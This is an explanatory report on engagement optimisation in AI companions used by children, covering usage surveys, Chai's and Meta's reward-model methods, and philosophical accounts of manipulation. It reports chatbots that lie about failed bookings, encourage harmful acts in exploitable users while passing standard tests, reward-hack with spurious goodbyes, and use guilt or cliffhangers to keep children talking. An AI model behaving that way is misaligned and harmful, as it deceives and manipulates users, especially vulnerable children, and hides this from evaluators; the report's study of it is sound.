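# Engagement optimisation in AI companions used by children: manipulation, deception and autonomy

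## AI companions and the children who use them

An AI companion is an AI system that offers an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, or that people regularly use for one. Some are apps built around a character, others are general chatbots that a user has come to treat as a friend, and a few are toys. Most are commercial products, and many earn more the longer people use them. Minors (people under 18) use them in large numbers, sometimes on services whose terms exclude them. The worry is that companies profit from holding the attention of users whose judgement and habits are still forming.

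Dedicated companion apps include Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Talkie. On Character.AI, users talk to characters drawn from fiction or real life and can create their own. Replika's users choose their companion's avatar, voice and personality traits. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) puts the worldwide audience of English-language companion apps at over 16 million people a day and 68 million a month, but doesn't say how many are minors. Novi, a little-known service, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), which reported that the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, was investigating the company's age checks. The researcher Michael Robb notes in a presentation on companions that Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenage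 suicides. Surveys from before the ban describe a product that teenagers can no longer use in the same way.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are built for questions and tasks, but users can also talk to them about a bad day. Snapchat's My AI falls between a general chatbot and a companion app, as an assistant inside an app where teenagers already message their friends. These products reach far more minors than any companion app does. Scientific American, citing the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported that 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT. More minors may therefore occasionally use general chatbots for company than use dedicated companion apps.

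A talking toy puts the same technology inside a plush animal or small robot. Software turns the child's speech into text, sends it to a language model over the internet and reads the reply aloud. The child may be too young to read a disclaimer, and a parent has usually bought and set up the toy.

### How a language model plays a character

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what plausibly comes next in a passage. To make it play a character, a company puts a description before the conversation, for example that the replies come from Mira, a sarcastic 19-year-old pilot who is fond of the user. The model then continues the text after the user's message with a line that would suit Mira. For the next reply, the software runs the description, the recent conversation and the new message through the model again. With a different description,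 the same model can play a maths tutor. Developers can also train a model further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. *Me, myself and AI* (Internet Matters, 2025), a British study of children and chatbots, classes Character.AI as a chatbot fine-tuned for companionship.

The model usually retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The surrounding software saves notes (a maths test on Thursday, a quarrel with a friend called Ella) and inserts the relevant ones before the model writes its next reply. This lets a companion called Mira ask on Friday how the test went. The persona's name, voice and manner stay the same from day to day, so the memories seem to belong to one character.

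Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, name four features that distinguish AI companions: memory, human-like design, constant availability and "affective mirroring", which means responding in the user's own emotional tone. None of these requires a special kind of model. A general chatbot with a memory and a warm voice has most of what a dedicated app has if a user comes back to it every night, so a definition of companions has to consider use as well as design.

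### What companies earn and what they measure

Companion products make money mainly from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and many combine these. A subscription might include longer memory, voice calls or a romantic mode. In-app purchases include virtual clothes, gifts and extra messages. Toy makers earn most of their money from selling the toy itself, unless they also charge a monthly fee.

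These business models reward different behaviour. Every reply costs the company money to compute, so a subscriber on a flat fee who talks all night is less profitable than one who talks for ten minutes, provided that both renew. If the company earns its money from advertising, the user who talks all night is worth more, as long as the adverts bring in more than the replies cost. A company that sells in-app purchases profits from the moments that make a user want the next item. Companies therefore do not all have a financial reason to maximise the time every child spends talking, but they all need users to come back.

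Companies track this with two measures. *Engagement* is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days returned. *Retention* is the share of new users who are still active a given number of days after they start. If 1,000 people install an app on the same day and 200 of them open it a week later, its seven-day retention is 20%.

The company's goal may be profit, users who are better off, or both. It can see minutes and return visits every day, but not whether a child has benefited, so it uses the minutes as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. If a girl sends 200 messages in an evening, the count doesn't show whether she was enjoying a long story she was inventing with a character or had wanted to stop an hour earlier.

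There is some evidence that young people use AI without enjoying it much. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey of 1,211 young Americans aged 9 to 17, in which AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI, and 15% of the 9- to 12-year-olds, enjoyed it "a lot". The institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, offers a benign explanation, which is that people rarely love a tool and many of these users treat AI as one. The survey shows that high use is weak evidence of enjoyment, but its question covered AI in general, so it cannot show how far engagement misleads as a measure of enjoyment in companion apps.

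### How many minors use them, and for what

The newest large survey, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), was published on 24 November. It questioned 2,004 minors aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, and found that 81% of children had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies that figure to ages 11 to 17, whereas Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17.

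Among the minors who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and 82% weekly, according to a Bengali news report on the research (bdnews24.com, 2026). Just over half used them for schoolwork, and a similar share used them to ask questions and follow their interests. Only 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. On the wider age base, that is about 7% of all the minors online. Yet just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with a chatbot, which included asking it to behave like a person. Evidently many teenagers who talk to a character do not think of it as company. *Children of the Digital Age* points out that the 9% does not measure harm either, since a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached, and another can rely on a chatbot for advice without calling that companionship.

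In the most recent large American survey, which the Youth AI Safety Institute published on 27 October 2026, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The share was 36% at age nine and 73% at age 13. Among teenagers, 47% used AI in their free time at least weekly, compared with 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Those who had used it the day before spent about an hour on it, whatever their age.

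These figures look lower than the British ones, but the questions differ too much to support a ranking of countries. An earlier survey from the same organisation, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), reports that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used chatbots by March, seven months before the institute published its "nearly half". The share of an age group that has *ever* used something seldom falls that fast, so the gap more likely arises because the later survey covered free time while the earlier one included school. British surveys show a similar discrepancy. Forrest (2026), in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, reports a poll of 2,087 teenagers in which 60% "currently" used generative AI, compared with Ofcom's 81% over six months.

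Survey wording matters even more for companions. The best-known figure, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (July 2025), is that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them in this way, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb's slides show that the questionnaire told respondents to exclude homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher on teenagers and technology, still thought the numbers might be slightly inflated if respondents had counted any chatbot, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

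A later survey gives her suspicion some support. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 1,458 US teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025, found that 64% used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the share using companions should not be higher than this, but 72% is. Differences in sampling and phrasing may explain part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from teenagers who interpreted "companion" broadly. The 72% is best read as the share who had ever chatted with an AI in a loosely social way, and it is a poor estimate of how many have an AI friend.

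Narrower questions bring the figures down, though not to a single number:

| Survey | Respondents | What the question counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | US teenagers | Used one for social interaction or relationships, including role-play and conversation practice | about 33% |
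| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US AI users aged 9 to 17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Ofcom, August–September 2026 | UK chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |

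The 37% includes anyone who had ever done this, even once. Only about 13% of the AI users in that survey discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly. An earlier Ofcom report from 2026, which DIGIT covered, found that 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

The Sciences Po and BEUC report cites an American poll in which 42% of teenagers said that they *or someone they know* had treated an AI companion as a friend. Questions like this do not measure how many teenagers have done so themselves, because one such teenager in a class of thirty could lead all thirty to answer yes.

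Judging by these surveys, most teenagers in both countries now use chatbots, and roughly a tenth to a third have used one socially or for emotional support. Fewer rely on one regularly. Much less is known about the youngest users. None of the surveys included children under eight, so they miss many of the children who are given talking toys.

### What young users say they gain

According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, entertainment and curiosity were the top reasons for using companions in the 2025 American survey. Roughly two in five users said they had applied skills practised with a companion in real life, and four in five still spent more time with real friends than with companions. One respondent to Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey listed inventing creatures ("my personal fave"), playing games and self-expression as uses.

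Others value a listener who is always there and does not judge. Young people in Internet Matters' research used chatbots to rehearse conversations they wanted to have with friends, or to ask what to wear. In its survey of 1,000 British minors aged 9 to 17, 35% of chatbot users said that using one felt like talking to a friend, and 12% said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to speak to. Among users with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help, those shares were 50% and 23%. Anyone who argues for taking companions away has to consider that doing so may leave some children with nobody to talk to.

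Most young Americans in the March 2026 survey said they would still turn to a person first about their feelings, with 56% choosing a trusted adult and 32% a friend. A chatbot was the first choice of 5% overall and 14% of those who often felt lonely.

These findings are all self-reported. A teenager who believes that practising with a companion helped her talk to a classmate may well be right, but the surveys did not compare her with a similar teenager who had practised with a sibling or had not practised at all. The same caution applies to the finding that about a third of companion users in the 2025 survey reported feeling uneasy about something a companion said or did.

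User counts also reveal little about what happens inside a long conversation. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper released alongside the November survey, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, and one concern may be how an exchange develops over time. For example, a twelve-year-old might type at eleven at night that she is going to sleep, and her companion might reply that it will be lonely without her and was just about to tell her a secret. If she then stays for another half hour, measured engagement rises by the same amount.

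Was she manipulated, meaning that the reply worked by bypassing her judgement or exploiting a weakness in it? Was she deceived about what the companion is, or what it feels and needs? If many evenings go this way, does she become less able to run her own life by reasons she accepts, at an age when she is still learning how?

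## How companions are optimised to keep people talking

Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a system so that measured engagement rises. Records of which past replies kept people talking are enough to make a companion answer "goodnight" with a reason to stay, even if nobody at the company wrote that reply or asked for it. The fullest public account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, and whose researchers published their method in 2023 with results from live users. The chatbot they used was weak by today's standards, but the method works the same way with a better one.

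### Chai's method

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, began with GPT-J, a small open language model, in a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. They then needed a number to push up, and chose mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of messages a user sends per session:

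MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) / n

Here n is the number of sessions and |C₁| is the number of user messages in the first session. Sessions of 4, 10 and 40 messages give a mean of 18, so one long conversation can raise the average well above what is typical. Chai's data had many long conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations ran to ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% passed 500 and 0.1% passed 5,000. The average of such skewed data does not settle on a stable value, however many sessions one collects, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This excluded the longest conversations, which are the first place to look for users who couldn't stop.

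Raising the average requires knowing which replies keep people talking. Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers based their labels on users' behaviour. They chose a number K and labelled a reply "engaging" if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and "not engaging" otherwise. With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it. K = 2 worked better, and higher values brought no further gain.

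They next trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that scores possible replies. It takes in the recent conversation and a candidate reply, r, and estimates the probability that the label would be 1:

R(r) = P(label = 1, given r and the conversation so far)

In the final step, while the user waits, the chatbot drafts several replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Chai normally used four drafts. Going from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but it also quadrupled the computing cost, and one added second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

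The filter changes which drafts reach the user, but it doesn't change the chatbot itself. The chatbot might have written any of those drafts without the filter.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose K is 2 and two children type "goodnight" in separate chats. The companion tells one child "Sleep well!", and the child puts the tablet down. No messages follow, so the reply is labelled 0. It tells the other child "Wait, one more thing". That child types "what?", reads the answer and types "ok but I really have to sleep". Two messages follow, so that reply is labelled 1, although the second message is an attempt to leave.

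After many such examples, the reward model scores replies higher at bedtime if they hold something back. Months later another child types "goodnight", and the chatbot drafts four replies:

- "Sleep well!" (score 0.22)
- "Night! Good luck with the maths test." (0.31)
- "Sweet dreams. Same time tomorrow?" (0.44)
- "Wait, I never told you what was in the box." (0.71)

The app sends the one about the box. Nobody at the company has decided that children should go to sleep later.

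If this child had been inventing a mystery with the character all evening and was hoping to hear about the box, she might also send two more messages, and the label would again be 1. Like a raw count of messages, the label doesn't show whether a child wanted to stop. More data or a larger reward model would make predictions of the label more accurate, but the label would be no better a measure of what the child wanted.

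### What happened when Chai tried it on users

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length by randomly assigning new and existing users to a chatbot with or without the reward model and following them for at least twelve hours. They measured retention over thirty days in groups of at least 10,000 new users. The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, but the largest gain in length in the detailed results is about 54%, and part of that gain came from switching to a different chatbot. With the chatbot unchanged, the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 51%.

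The retention figure is relative. If 10 in every 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that number to 13.

Chai's app also has a button that asks for a different reply, which gave the researchers another label to train on. They compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
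|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected raised retention twice as much but barely lengthened conversations. Training a reward model on explicit approval, by having it predict which replies would earn the top star rating, lengthened conversations by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error.

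Minutes and messages were therefore a poor proxy even for Chai's own commercial goal. This is mildly reassuring, because it gives a company that cares about retention some reason not to prolong every conversation. But retention is also an imperfect proxy for what a child wants, since she can return every day to something she would like to give up. Irvine and colleagues do not break their results down by age, so how minors responded is unknown.

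### Meta's hearts

Meta trained its general chatbot, Meta AI, on a different signal, the hearts that users can add to replies. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

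Meta's researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Chai had used its reward model as a filter, but Meta's researchers used theirs, along with reward models for helpfulness and safety, to retrain the chatbot. They fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

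| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 1 heart per thousand replies to 1.28. The drop in helpfulness was clearer, and it grew with the weight. Safety got slightly worse at a weight of 0.1 and no worse at higher weights. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These are the ways people use a general chatbot as a companion, so a company that trains one model for everybody on this signal will change it most for the people who use it as a friend.

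The chatbot trained most heavily on heart reactions began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. This unintended behaviour arose because people tend to put a heart on the message that closes a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, where a model exploits a surface feature that happens to correlate with the reward.

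Chai's labels favoured replies that drew another message, while Meta's hearts favoured replies that sounded like a fond farewell. Meta's mistake would have been better for a twelve-year-old at bedtime, because it ended conversations early. The choice of signal determines how the companion's behaviour is distorted, so knowing that a company "learns from user feedback" is of little use without knowing which feedback. Han and colleagues name retention, engagement and trust as signals to try next. Training on retention would presumably stop the early goodbyes, but it might well encourage cliffhangers.

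### Training on approval can single out the vulnerable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such training leads a chatbot to treat some users worse than others, which neither company's experiment did. They used simulated users because deliberately training a chatbot to harm real ones would be unethical. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards the approved replies and away from the others, then repeated the process with the new version. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: talking through a personal problem, booking travel, getting advice on a risky choice, and discussing politics.

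Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot began to encourage them. When a booking failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. When giving advice, it left out the dangers of what the user was considering. It also agreed with even the most extreme political views.

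Most real users are not like this, so in the setting about personal problems the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users exploitable, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. The chatbot still targeted exploitable users when the backgrounds no longer described anyone as gullible.

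Williams and colleagues did not simulate children, but the mechanism needs only a group of users who reward different replies from other users and can be recognised from what they write. A child who mentions her teacher, her bedtime and her spelling test is easy to recognise. A company with real feedback data could find out whether children also reward worse replies than adults do.

The obvious remedies helped less than hoped. Adding safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, although it did improve scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling.

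These results call for caution for two main reasons. The researchers designed the exploitable users to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what training does with such feedback, but not how common that feedback is. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm. A companion that optimises over months of conversation would be more worrying, but this experiment is not evidence that anyone can yet build one.

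*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested eleven leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also made people trust the models more. If people give higher ratings to models that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the models agree more.

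Warmth has a similar drawback. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warmer gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points in general and 11 when the user had stated a false belief. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes sycophancy worse. Together, these findings suggest that a warm companion is especially likely to tell an upset teenager that she was right in a quarrel with a friend.

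A chatbot can become flattering without its company intending it. *Position* (2026) argues that flattery follows predictably when the people who label training data reward affirmation, and cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw updates that had made its chatbot too flattering.

### Features around the model

Training shapes what a companion says, while product features affect when people use it and how hard it is to leave. Notifications bring back users who had not planned to open the app. A streak counts consecutive days of use, and a child who misses a day loses the count she has built up. Chai limited people on its free version to 70 messages a day, a stopping point they could pay to remove. Its data show a spike in conversations exactly 70 messages long, from users who had used their whole allowance in one chat.

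Memory helps to make a chatbot a companion, but the best evidence so far, which comes from adults, suggests that it does little to keep people talking. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory and found the chatbot slightly more like a friend, but no more engaging or likeable over a month. A month may be too short to show an effect. A warm manner may also already make people feel remembered, since participants found the warmer versions more personalised even when these had no memory.

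How much notifications and streaks add is harder to say. Chai and Meta varied the replies in their experiments and left such features alone.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users against their own interests, to what a chatbot says. Its engagement category covers output that steers people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". The same tactic can be both a product feature and generated text, as in a notification in which Mira, the invented pilot, writes that she has been thinking about you.

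The distinction still matters for anyone trying to change a product. A parent can see a streak and switch off notifications, but can't see a reward model. A company could remove a filter like Chai's without changing the chatbot, but it would have to retrain or replace the model to undo training like Meta's. A company could also truthfully say that minors get no streaks or notifications while giving them a chatbot it had tuned for retention.

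### What companies optimise now

Chai has been unusually open about optimising for engagement. *Blending Is All You Need*, a paper from the company (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), calls user engagement "the main objective function" and defines it as the average time spent per visiting user. The chatbots in the study still used the kind of filtering that Chai had described in 2023. In a thirty-day live test, a system that picked at random among three small models for each reply beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention. Lu and colleagues conclude that users found the blend more engaging, entertaining and useful, but they measured time spent and return visits, neither of which shows that users found it more useful.

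Meta's paper shows that the company trained versions of its chatbot on a signal it chose partly for its link to user retention, and tested them on the public. It doesn't show which version, if any, Meta kept.

The evidence about Character.AI consists largely of accusations. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company's characters entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It quotes a co-founder, Noam Shazeer, on wanting to "launch as fast as we can" and letting people use the product however they wanted. Those remarks suggest haste, but they don't show what the company trained its models to maximise. Better evidence would be internal records of what its reward models predicted, or of the metrics staff used to choose between two versions of a chatbot.

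Character.AI's parent company is in bankruptcy, and in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states object that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a purchaser could reverse them. The company also holds a large store of private conversations, including children's. Unless the court restricts their use, these could be valuable to a buyer for training chatbots to keep people talking. In Chai's experiments, every tenfold increase in the number of logged replies used for training added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

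Chatbots' behaviour also provides indirect evidence. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score each reply for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or personal experience. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Either training on users' approval or a deliberate decision to give chatbots more personality would produce that trend.

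It is reasonable to infer that most companion apps optimise for engagement, given their business model and what Chai has published, but this hasn't yet been documented for each product.

### Do people return because they benefit?

Companies can reply that people come back to things that are good for them. Irvine and colleagues assume something like this when they treat longer conversations and return visits as signs that users are enjoying themselves. The assumption has some basis, since people reread favourite novels and ring the same friend every Sunday, and they usually delete an app if they get nothing out of it.

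Kirk and colleagues in effect tested this defence with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the chatbot's relationship-seeking by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, from cold and formal to effusive. They measured "liking" (how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot) separately from "wanting" (chiefly how sad people felt when conversations ended).

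In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of wanting, rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

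Yet after four weeks these versions had produced no detectable improvement in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. They lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the colder versions did, but that advantage faded.

In this trial, enjoyment of the chatbot wore off while the wish to continue grew. This weakens the defence that a companion, like a good film, needn't cure loneliness as long as people enjoy it, though that is a fair point about entertainment. The pattern was far from universal: 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but 45% came to like and want it more, which is roughly what the defence predicts. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of one that avoided relationships, one extra person would want it more while liking it less. When people also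 used it for emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11.

People liked the AI most, and grew most attached to it, when it was moderately relationship-seeking, while the most effusive version put them off. A company that adjusted its companion's warmth to maximise return visits would therefore probably settle near the level that creates the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

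Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the trial measured their stated wish to continue, not whether they would have opened an app unprompted. They were also all adults. Children may tire of a chatbot sooner or become attached faster, and the trial does not show which. Its point about measurement still carries over, because most training relies on people's reactions to single conversations, and in this trial such early reactions overstated how much people would like a relationship-seeking chatbot a few weeks later.

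Recognising flattery may not protect users from it. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants who could spot overt flattery still felt drawn in by it. Users can also stay in a conversation without enjoying it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), an experiment on companions' farewell messages, examines whether people keep talking out of enjoyment or out of curiosity, guilt or anger.

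A company that believes its young users return because they benefit could test this by asking a random sample the next morning whether they were glad they had kept talking. Or it could have the companion end the conversation at the first "goodnight" for half of its young users, and compare the two groups' sleep and mood a month later. If the company is right, the group whose conversations ended at the first "goodnight" should be no better off than the other.

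## Manipulation: when keeping a child talking bypasses judgement

There are many ways to keep a child in a conversation, and plenty of them are harmless. Philosophers disagree about what makes the others manipulative, and their disagreements matter for companions. Consider a 12-year-old who meant to stop but stays another twenty minutes for one of these reasons:

- A maths tutor tells her that she nearly had the last one and offers another exercise.
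- In a story she is making up with a companion, a fox is sad because he has lost his sister, and she wants to help him look.
- A companion answers "goodnight" with "Don't go, I'll be lonely."
- A companion answers "goodnight" with "Wait, I never told you what was in the box."
- An app warns her that her 40-day streak will end at midnight.

Measured engagement rises by the same amount each time.

### Hidden influence

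*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion usually happen in the open.

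The tutor's offer is open, and the child can weigh up whether she wants more practice. The fox is harmless too, since a 12-year-old knows that stories can make her sad.

The lonely companion is a harder case because its plea is open. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, because people can take account of an influence they have noticed. But the child can't see that a reward model may have picked this reply, or the one about the box, because similar replies kept other users talking. A 16-year-old who knows how apps make money may recognise the trick, while a seven-year-old is simply curious about what was in the box. On this account, the same sentence can manipulate one minor and not another, so a company can't rule out manipulation just by reading the script.

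The streak resembles a prompt Uber showed drivers when they tried to leave its app. The prompt reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal, which exploited their wish to keep making progress. Susser and colleagues do not conclude that every such prompt is manipulative, because many people understand what these prompts are doing.

The main objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though they are hard to miss (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). A child may know that her companion is trying to make her feel guilty and stay anyway. It would be odd to say that the companion isn't manipulating her just because she noticed.

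### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the decision at hand, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person away from these ideals.

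The lonely companion acts on the child's emotions. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will eat where he wants, although it is her turn to choose. She need not believe anything false, but she gives his wishes more weight than they deserve. The child does the same if she lets a companion's supposed loneliness determine when she goes to bed. The box acts on her desires. She thinks she ought to sleep, but the message gives her a stronger wish to stay. Noggle counts this kind of temptation as manipulation. The streak makes a number seem more important than it is. By contrast, the fox's sadness suits the story, and the tutor's exercise may be just what she needs.

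This account explains why the same technique can be acceptable in one case and objectionable in another. If the companion had said, "Go to sleep, and I'll tell you tomorrow what was in the box," it would have used the same curiosity to move the child towards what she already thinks she should do. For Noggle this isn't manipulation, provided that whoever is responsible also thinks she should sleep. Susser and colleagues could still object if the influence were hidden, because they hold that even well-meant manipulation harms a person's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The kinder message might also bring the child back the next day, so a company that cares about retention could have reason to prefer it.

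It is hard to set the standard this account needs, such as how much a child should care about the end of a story at ten at night. Nagging and emotional blackmail are also hard for this account to explain, because they can succeed without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version, from 2025, in which Noggle treats giving in to such pressure as a mistake in itself, because the person acts against her own better judgement.

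### Pressure and exploited weakness

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a form of pressure. The encyclopedia discusses an example from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it because refusing would be awkward. This pressure is stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness that makes the target unable to resist.

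The lonely companion resembles the doctor because it makes the child feel bad about leaving. The streak also puts pressure on her to stay, since missing one night erases a forty-day count. The box barely counts as pressure, because a child who leaves only misses finding out what is inside. It might still exploit a weakness. Curiosity is useful in a classroom, but it can become a weakness at bedtime if a tired child can't act on her own view that she should stop.

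Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases, but leaves it unclear why both count as manipulation.

The accounts give these verdicts on the five cases, assuming that somebody intends the effect:

| Case | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Pressure or exploited weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
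| Another exercise | No | No, if the practice is useful | No |
| The sad fox | No | No | No |
| "I'll be lonely" | Only if the child can't see how it works | Yes | Yes |
| The box at bedtime | Only if the child can't see how it works | Yes, as temptation | Only if she can't easily resist |
| The streak | Doubtful, since the count is visible | Yes, if it inflates the number's importance | Yes, if she can't easily resist |

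They agree about the harmless cases and disagree most about the box. Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover everything people call manipulation. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, suggests that it often matters more to identify what prompted the complaint and ask whether that is a problem. With a companion, the complaint is usually that a child said she was leaving and the reply kept her there without giving a good reason to stay. A parent or regulator can look for that in a transcript without first choosing a definition.

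### Manipulation that nobody intended

A reward model can select the message about the box without anyone at the company intending it. Susser and colleagues, like Noggle in his 1996 paper, make intention part of the definition of manipulation. Noggle argues that a person who sincerely says something false isn't lying, and that it makes little sense to forbid people from doing something they can't tell they are doing. He accepts that a child who sulks because she truly thinks her wishes matter most is not being manipulative. By the same reasoning, neither is a designer who sincerely believes that long chats are good for lonely children, even if the belief is badly wrong.

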